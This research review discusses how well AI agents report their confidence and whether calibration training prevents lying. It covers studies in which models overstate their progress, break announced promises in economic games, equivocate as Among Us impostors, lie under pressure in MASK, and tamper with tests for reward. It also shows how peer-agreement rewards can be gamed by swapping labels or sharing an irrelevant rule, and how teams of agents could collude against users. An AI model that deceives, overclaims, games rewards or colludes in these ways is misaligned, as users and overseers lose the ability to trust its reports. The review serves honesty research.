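Across all the tasks, bug-hunting reduced overconfidence in every model, but for different reasons. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so a simple numerical correction of its ordinary estimates worked even better. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches, which suggests the search for bugs turned up useful evidence, although these differences could be due to chance.

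Before starting work, the three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An agent that checks its confidence by consulting other models may therefore get the same overestimate, even when the models come from different developers.

Agents also overstate their progress while they work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, one agent reported that its pipeline was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17. The standard method it was trying to improve scored 3,395. The agent made such statements after changing its code or starting a job, not after checking the results. Whether this is an overclaim, as Smyth and colleagues use the term, depends on whether the poor score was already in the agent's log.

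The models in these studies have since been replaced, and results on the factual tests can change a lot in a year, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

### What a running estimate should predict

Researchers don't all ask an agent for the same thing when they ask how confident it is partway through a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the figure should be the chance of eventual success:

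c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

Here c_t is the agent's confidence at step t, h_t is everything it has seen and done so far, and Y is 1 if it eventually solves the task. Judging whether each step is correct would be simpler, but a long task usually has many valid routes, so there may be no single correct step.

A test of such estimates also has to check whether they reflect how the agent's work is going or just follow a simpler pattern. If failed attempts usually take longer than successful ones, an agent that lowers its confidence a little at every step will report lower confidence, on average, in failed attempts. Its AUROC over all the steps would look respectable even though its confidence depended only on the step number. Comparing attempts at the same step removes this effect, and comparing attempts at tasks of similar difficulty removes the effect of difficulty.

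Models may contain better information about their chances of success than they report. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used agents' internal activations to predict whether the agents would succeed. Across command-line, database and Python tasks, this worked better than methods based on the text and probabilities the models produced. The three models had between about 7 and 14 billion parameters. If larger agents have a similar signal, their inflated estimates are partly a failure to report information they already contain, which training could correct. A developer with access to the model's internals could also read the signal directly instead of relying on the agent's estimate.

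### When a tool inflates confidence

Tools can change an agent's confidence as well as its answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a search tool with a Python interpreter, which runs code and returns the result. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, when prompted to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning to use it. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so lower is better.

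| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Python | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its errors, while the interpreter made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, as with the five passages about *The Girl*, whereas a faulty program often stops with an error message. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference, since the model was trained with it for both tools.

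The contrast is smaller than it looks. Even with the interpreter, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was close to 0.9, so a user could not have relied on that confidence in either case. Search also raised the model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, though its confidence became a weaker sign of which answers were wrong. The experiment used a single small model, and larger ones may weigh evidence better.

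Commercial models also make fewer errors with search, but their answers still include claims that their sources don't support. HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, covers 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 gave false or unsupported information in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it.

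The researchers checked separately whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. On research questions, search cut Claude's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, Claude usually cited real sources, but a real source was still weak evidence that the claim was right.

Developers' own figures show improvement too. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on its test of answering with search, and 35% fewer on questions answered from memory. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8% was the highest of 15 models. These results are self-reported, and Google DeepMind used the test to help promote its model. The overall score measures accuracy, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from declined ones. It also doesn't measure whether an agent falsely claims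 to have finished its work.

An outside check of Google's search summaries found that accuracy can rise while honest use of evidence falls. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google for the *New York Times*, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. After Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of right answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of those right answers, up from 37% before the upgrade. The share of all answers that were both right and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

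Google disputes the study, partly because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people usually search for. Oumi also used an AI model to check the answers, and that model makes mistakes. If the figures are roughly right, the summaries became more accurate while their links became less reliable in showing where the answers came from. In one case the system found the page listing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but still reported no record of his induction.

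### Training agents to judge their tools

An agent also has to judge whether a search is worth making, and the untrained model of Eisenstein and colleagues did this badly. One remedy, MASH, penalizes excessive searching, much as collaborative self-play does. Xuan and colleagues note that MASH also encourages a model to abstain, and they used it as a baseline for their own method, which rewards search agents for accurate confidence.

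For an answer with stated confidence q, their reward is

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is right, and −β₂q² if it is wrong

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the stated confidence affects the reward. If they are equal, the model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being right, as under RLCR. But here a right answer always earns at least 1, while a wrong one never earns more than 0. Under RLCR, right and wrong answers earn the same when given with zero confidence, and Xuan and colleagues thought this overlap could make training unstable.

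Researchers trained three models of three to seven billion parameters to search a stored copy of Wikipedia. Calibration error fell by up to 68% compared with the baselines, and AUROC rose by up to 17%, while accuracy stayed close to that of agents rewarded only for correct answers. The rise in AUROC shows that the training did more than rescale the agents' confidence. Calibration also improved when the agents searched the live web, where results are less tidy.

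## Would this training stop an agent from lying?

The calibration tests described so far give an agent no reason to mislead anyone, so an agent that hedges accurately in all of them can still lie when it has something to gain.

For Ren and colleagues, a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, and collaborative self-play doesn't measure belief. The reward depends on whether the team is right, not on whether each copy says what it thinks. The copies also have no reason to deceive each other, because they share one score and a helper that passes on a name it considers wrong can expect to lower its own reward.

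Eisenstein and colleagues argue that collaboration works better when participants are truthful about what they know. They do not claim to have prevented lying. The training reduces misleading confidence, but it seldom includes situations where telling the truth lowers an agent's reward.

### Could accurate reporting become a habit?

Suppose one agent follows the rule "report your confidence accurately" and another follows the rule "say whatever raises your score". In collaborative self-play they nearly always choose the same labels, because accurate labels usually raise the score, and when they choose the same labels they get the same reward. In the few cases where the rules differ, such as when a helper's friend is confident but usually wrong, the second rule earns more reward.

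The difference would appear after training. Suppose a travel company gives its agent credit for each booking, and a traveller asks whether a hotel has a pool. The agent has searched and found nothing about one. An agent with the first rule would mark its answer as a guess, while an agent with the second would say that the hotel has a pool.

In the method's defence, training may create a habit that persists when the incentives change. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its examples when it sees similar prompts, regardless of why those examples scored well. After thousands of examples that pair weak memory with HEDGE, the model may hedge whenever its memory is weak, even if a confident answer would score higher.

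Some evidence suggests that this training would stop an agent from lying. When Eisenstein and colleagues tested the trained model alone, with no teammate and no score to protect, its hedges were still more reliable than the untrained model's, so hedging doesn't need an immediate reward. But overclaiming wasn't rewarded in those tests either, so they can't show whether the model would still hedge reliably if it were. Other results suggest that honesty learned in self-play depends on the incentives during training. Hedging got worse when the asker could identify its helpers and no longer needed their labels. Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agents, which also learned by self-play, began to feign interest in worthless items because doing so increased their reward.

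A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the training creates a habit of hedging. Researchers could tell a model that it earns a point for every answer a listener accepts, then count how many of its hedges disappear. If a model trained by collaborative self-play kept clearly more of its hedges than the same model with prompting only, that would be good evidence for a habit. Eisenstein and colleagues ran no such test.

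### When interests diverge

Economists have studied what a speaker will reveal to a listener who wants something different. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and can send any message without penalty. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

Let the sender's information be a number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For an AI agent, θ could be the chance that its answer is right, and the receiver's action a could be how heavily a user relies on that answer. Their losses are

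receiver's loss = (a − θ)²

sender's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The user does best by relying on the answer as much as it deserves. The agent wants the user to rely on it more than that, by an amount b called the bias. If b is zero, the two have a common interest, as the copies do in collaborative self-play.

With a bias of 0.1, the agent can't credibly report θ itself. If the user believed exact figures, an agent with θ = 0.5 would report 0.6. A user who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the agent would report 0.7, and so on. A vaguer message can still work. Suppose the agent says "low" when θ is below some cutoff x and "high" when it is above. The user responds to each message with the middle of its range, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. At the cutoff, the agent must be indifferent between the messages, so the action it prefers must lie halfway between the two responses:

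x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the user's responses are 0.15 and 0.65. An agent with θ = 0.25 does best if the user chooses 0.35. This is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the agent says "low". An agent with θ = 0.35 does best if the user chooses 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high".

An equilibrium with N different messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases.

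| Bias | Number of messages | Cutoffs | User's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

From a bias of 0.25, the agent's words convey nothing, and the user does no better than by assuming θ = 0.5 every time.

The two messages can be read as HEDGE and ANSWER. With no bias, the best cutoff is 0.5, and answers marked ANSWER are right 75% of the time. With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff falls to 0.3, and they are right only 65% of the time. An agent that learned its labels with partners that shared its goals would therefore have a reason to use ANSWER more loosely once it wanted a user's trust as an end in itself.

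In equilibrium, the user knows how loosely the agent uses each label, so the user loses detail but is not deceived. Real users often take words at face value, which lets the agent mislead them. The model also leaves out reputation and any check on the message. Calibration rewards add such a check by penalizing inaccurate reports. If the user believes the reported figure q and training adds λ(q − θ)² to the agent's loss, the agent's best report is θ + b/(1 + λ), so a λ of 4 reduces the exaggeration from 0.1 to 0.02.

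### Breaking promises in games

In 2026 several research groups published experiments in which language models with partly conflicting interests talk before they act. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick on six well-known games from economics. Five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then privately chose what to do. The announcements were not binding. After each round the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

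In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives $10 worth of enjoyment and adds $8 to the bill, while the cheap one gives $5 worth and adds $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if they all order the cheap dish and $2 ahead if they all order the expensive one. But a diner who is the only one to order the expensive dish comes out $6.80 ahead, so each has a reason to promise to order the cheap dish and then order the expensive one.

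In the weakest-link game, by contrast, no player gains by misleading the others. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own, so everyone does best when all choose 5.

The table shows how often an agent's action differed from its announcement when all five agents were copies of one model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
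|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar (going out pays only if fewer than half go) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing (the lake collapses if the total catch is too large) | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one player must give up a reward or all lose) | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods (the group gains from contributions, but each player gains by withholding them) | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
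| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Each model's honesty varied from game to game. Claude kept its word in all 1,000 of its weakest-link decisions but broke it in 61.9% of its volunteer's dilemma decisions. GPT-5.2's rate of breaking its word ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama's from about 10% to 98.6%. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but this combines Claude's lowest rate with Llama's highest.

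Claude's perfect record in a game where interests coincide did not predict its behaviour where they conflict, which is a reason not to rely on habit to prevent lying. Collaborative self-play trains and rewards agents only where interests coincide. However, Claude was not trained by that method, so its results don't rule out that such training could create a stronger habit.

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had described more than 90% of the breaks beforehand in their private plans. These breaks come close to lies in Ren and colleagues' sense, because the agent announced an intention that its own plan contradicted. But the plan is also model-generated text, and may not reveal what produced the agent's choice. Shi and colleagues also prompted each agent to maximize its own outcome and to plan its action and its announcement as separate items. Some of the models may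 have treated false announcements as an accepted part of play, like bluffing in poker. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

Players who ordered a different dish from the one they had announced didn't always hurt the others. In the diner's dilemma, copies of Llama announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning an average of $2.99, close to the best shared result. Copies of GPT-5.2 went against their announcements almost as often, but they did so by ordering the expensive dish, and they earned $2.

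Honesty also did not always bring cooperation. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements in the public goods game fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, but most copies had stopped promising to contribute rather than started contributing. By the last round, each copy was earning about 5 tokens, which is what players get when nobody contributes.

Trusting other agents can be dangerous in groups that mix models. When one Llama agent played the diner's dilemma with four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 did not. Collaborative self-play strengthens an asker's trust in ANSWER. That trust is useful among copies that share a score, but an outside agent with other interests could exploit it.

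### What counts as a broken promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, ran the same six games for a single round with nine models and found that they broke their assigned promises in an average of 56.6% of scenarios. Each prompt told the model what it had supposedly announced, so that every model faced the same choices. Breaking such a promise is not a lie by the definition used here, because the model never made the statement.

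Some of the rates are what one would expect from a model that ignores its assigned promise. In the public goods game, a player always earns most by contributing nothing. The assigned promises are spread evenly from 0 to 5 tokens, so a model that never contributes will break its promise five times in six, or 83% of the time, which was GPT-5's rate. In the diner's dilemma, always ordering the expensive dish breaks half the promises, and GPT-5's rate was 50%.

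The models' explanations fit this reading. Another model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for signs of awareness, and most of the reasoning from most of the models showed little or none. The study's evidence better supports the claim that an assigned commitment has little effect on models when nothing enforces it than the title's claim that they "easily break public promises for self-interest".

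The rate of broken promises also depended heavily on the game. In groups of three, Qwen3-235B never broke its promise in the volunteer's dilemma, but broke it in 83% of scenarios in both the El Farol bar and the public goods game.

Permission to lie seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) built a game in which agents compete for resources, can attack their neighbours and may declare their next attack in advance. Some agents made false declarations even without permission to lie. Explicit permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct betrayal. Agents lied less when they could see the state of their shared environment.

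### Evasion without false statements

An agent can also mislead by being vague. In the game Among Us, most players are crew members who must finish tasks, and a few are secret impostors who try to kill them. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all copies of Meta's Llama 3.2.

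Another model, Gemini, classified the deceptive remarks. It labelled 91.2% as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), only 2.2% as false statements, and 0.7% as withholding a relevant fact. It could not classify the rest. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but no type of deception reliably predicted who won.

The low rate of false statements is not strong evidence of honesty. One of the study's examples of equivocation is a player who admits being near a room but claims not to have seen much. An innocent player who really saw little would say the same thing. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 remarks, but the coders also couldn't tell from the words alone what a speaker knew.

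Collaborative self-play mainly discourages overconfidence, not feigned doubt. An agent with something to hide could learn to mark a well-supported answer HEDGE. Nobody could tell from one reply whether the doubt was real, but a pattern across many replies would reveal it. If the agent's hedged answers are right 30% of the time on ordinary questions and 90% of the time on questions where the truth is inconvenient, it is probably feigning doubt. This test needs an answer key and a set of inconvenient questions, and calibration tests normally include only the answer key.

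### Scoring messages against other agents

If the copies are honest because they have a common interest, one remedy is to change the rewards in other settings so that agents benefit from honesty there too. Ohsawa designed such a reward in *Truthful Self-Play* (2023) for agents that see different parts of a situation and don't share a score. Ordinary self-play can lead such agents to conceal information or deceive each other.

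The method adapts peer prediction, a technique from economics for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. It uses other participants' behaviour as the check. In Ohsawa's version, a message from agent j to agent i receives the score

score = log P(action taken by i | message from j)

The score is −0.69 if the message gave the receiver's eventual action a probability of 0.5, and −1.39 if it gave a probability of 0.25. The algorithm then subtracts the average score, so the extra rewards change each agent's incentives without changing the group's total reward.

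Ohsawa argues mathematically that this leads the agents to send truthful messages and achieve the best result for the group. The method also outperformed the others compared on pursuit, traffic and StarCraft tasks with up to 20 agents. These agents were small networks that exchanged lists of numbers, so their success doesn't show that the reward would make language models honest. Ohsawa also assumes that the agents start with the same expectations, which is reasonable for copies of one model but not for agents from competing companies.

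A more basic problem is that the formula scores a message by how likely the receiver's action is given that message, not by whether the message is true. A false message that persuades the receiver to act with confidence therefore gets a high score. Ohsawa's argument rules this out only if its assumptions hold.

Rewards based on agreement have a further weakness, which appears in a proof in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025). This method rewards language models for reports that are informative about each other's reports. Suppose two agents judge whether statements are true. The reward depends on

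D = P(both say true) × P(both say false) − P(only the first says true) × P(only the second says true)

and is proportional to the square of D. In an invented example, both agents honestly say "true" for 40% of the statements, both say "false" for 40%, and they disagree on the rest, 10% each way.

| How the agents report | D | D² |
|---|---|---|
| Both honestly | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| One swaps "true" and "false" | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
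| One answers at random | 0 | 0 |
| Both say "true" if the statement is long, as half of them are | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The reward discourages random answers, but an agent that reverses every answer earns as much as an honest one, as stated in the proof. Collaborative self-play has the same problem if agents swap the ANSWER and HEDGE labels. The last row shows how agents could earn even more by all following a rule that has nothing to do with the truth. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it compares honest judgements only with altered versions of those judgements. Copies of one model are especially likely to settle on the same irrelevant rule.

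### Comparing statements with beliefs

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues tests for lying more directly. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then raises the same fact in a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a role as spokesperson for a company with something to hide. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie.

Ren and colleagues found that leading models of early 2025 often lied under such pressure, and that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Better calibration might not make models more honest either, although the experiments didn't test that.

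The method assumes that a model answers the neutral questions sincerely. A model that gave the same false answer in both settings would pass. Developers would also need to be careful about using the comparison as a reward, because a model could score well by changing its neutral answers to match its lies, much as Evans and colleagues feared. The test leaves out most of the questions on which an agent should hedge, because a model's answers to those questions vary.

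A variation could cover those questions by comparing hedges instead of answers. Suppose an agent hedges on 40 of 100 questions when it has nothing to gain, but on only 10 of them when it earns a point for each answer a user accepts. Its knowledge hasn't changed, so the 30 missing hedges are evidence that it misreports its confidence to earn points. Researchers could apply this test to agents trained by collaborative self-play, by calibration rewards or by neither.

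### Rewarding a confession separately

OpenAI researchers proposed another remedy in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, it is asked to write a confession stating whether the answer followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it.

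In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the separate reward is meant to remove the bias from the second message. Suppose a model tampers with a program's tests and earns 1 point because the program then passes. If admitting this reduced the reward to zero, the model would need more than 1 point for honesty to make the admission worthwhile. When the rewards are separate, any positive reward for an honest confession is enough.

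The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or trying to exploit a scoring system. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to about a fifth of its misbehaviour. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, because the model already confessed fairly often.

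This is some evidence that honest reporting can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but the training rewarded honesty about misconduct directly, which collaborative self-play does not. Confessions also leave the original lie in place, so they help only if somebody reads them before acting on the answer. A model can't confess a mistake it hasn't detected, and a judge that can't detect a lie may reward a false confession. The separation must also last, because if developers later penalize answers for what the confessions reveal, they restore the incentive to conceal.

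### Who counts as a friend?

Collaborative self-play improves the reports that agents make to each other, but the user is outside the team and receives only the asker's last message, whose label doesn't affect the reward. If both helpers hedge and the asker passes on one of their guesses as ANSWER, the user receives a guess presented as knowledge, even though the helpers reported accurately. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by deploying a single copy in the helper's role, but a company that deployed the whole team would depend on the asker's label.

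Agents may also share interests with one audience but not another. The copies in a sales team may have the same interests as each other but very different interests from the customer. They could exchange precise information within the team and tell the customer almost nothing, as in Crawford and Sobel's model when the bias is above 0.25. Similarly, in Among Us games with several impostors, the impostors share an interest in defeating the crew. More accurate communication within a team can also make its members better at acting together against their instructions.

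A developer could add a user to the game, played by a copy of the model, who must decide how far to rely on the final answer. The team's score could depend on how well that decision turns out, so the asker's label would affect the reward. This would help only if the simulated user had the same goals as real users. Scoring the team on how often the user accepts its answers would restore the bias, because the team would gain by making weak answers sound convincing.

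Teams do have one advantage over a lone agent, because their internal messages leave a record. If both helpers marked their replies HEDGE and the asker had no other evidence, an auditor could flag a confident final answer as an overclaim. A lone agent answering from memory would leave no such messages to check its answer against. The check depends on the helpers continuing to report accurately when they know an auditor will read their messages, and it would miss overclaims if all the copies shared the same mistaken confidence.
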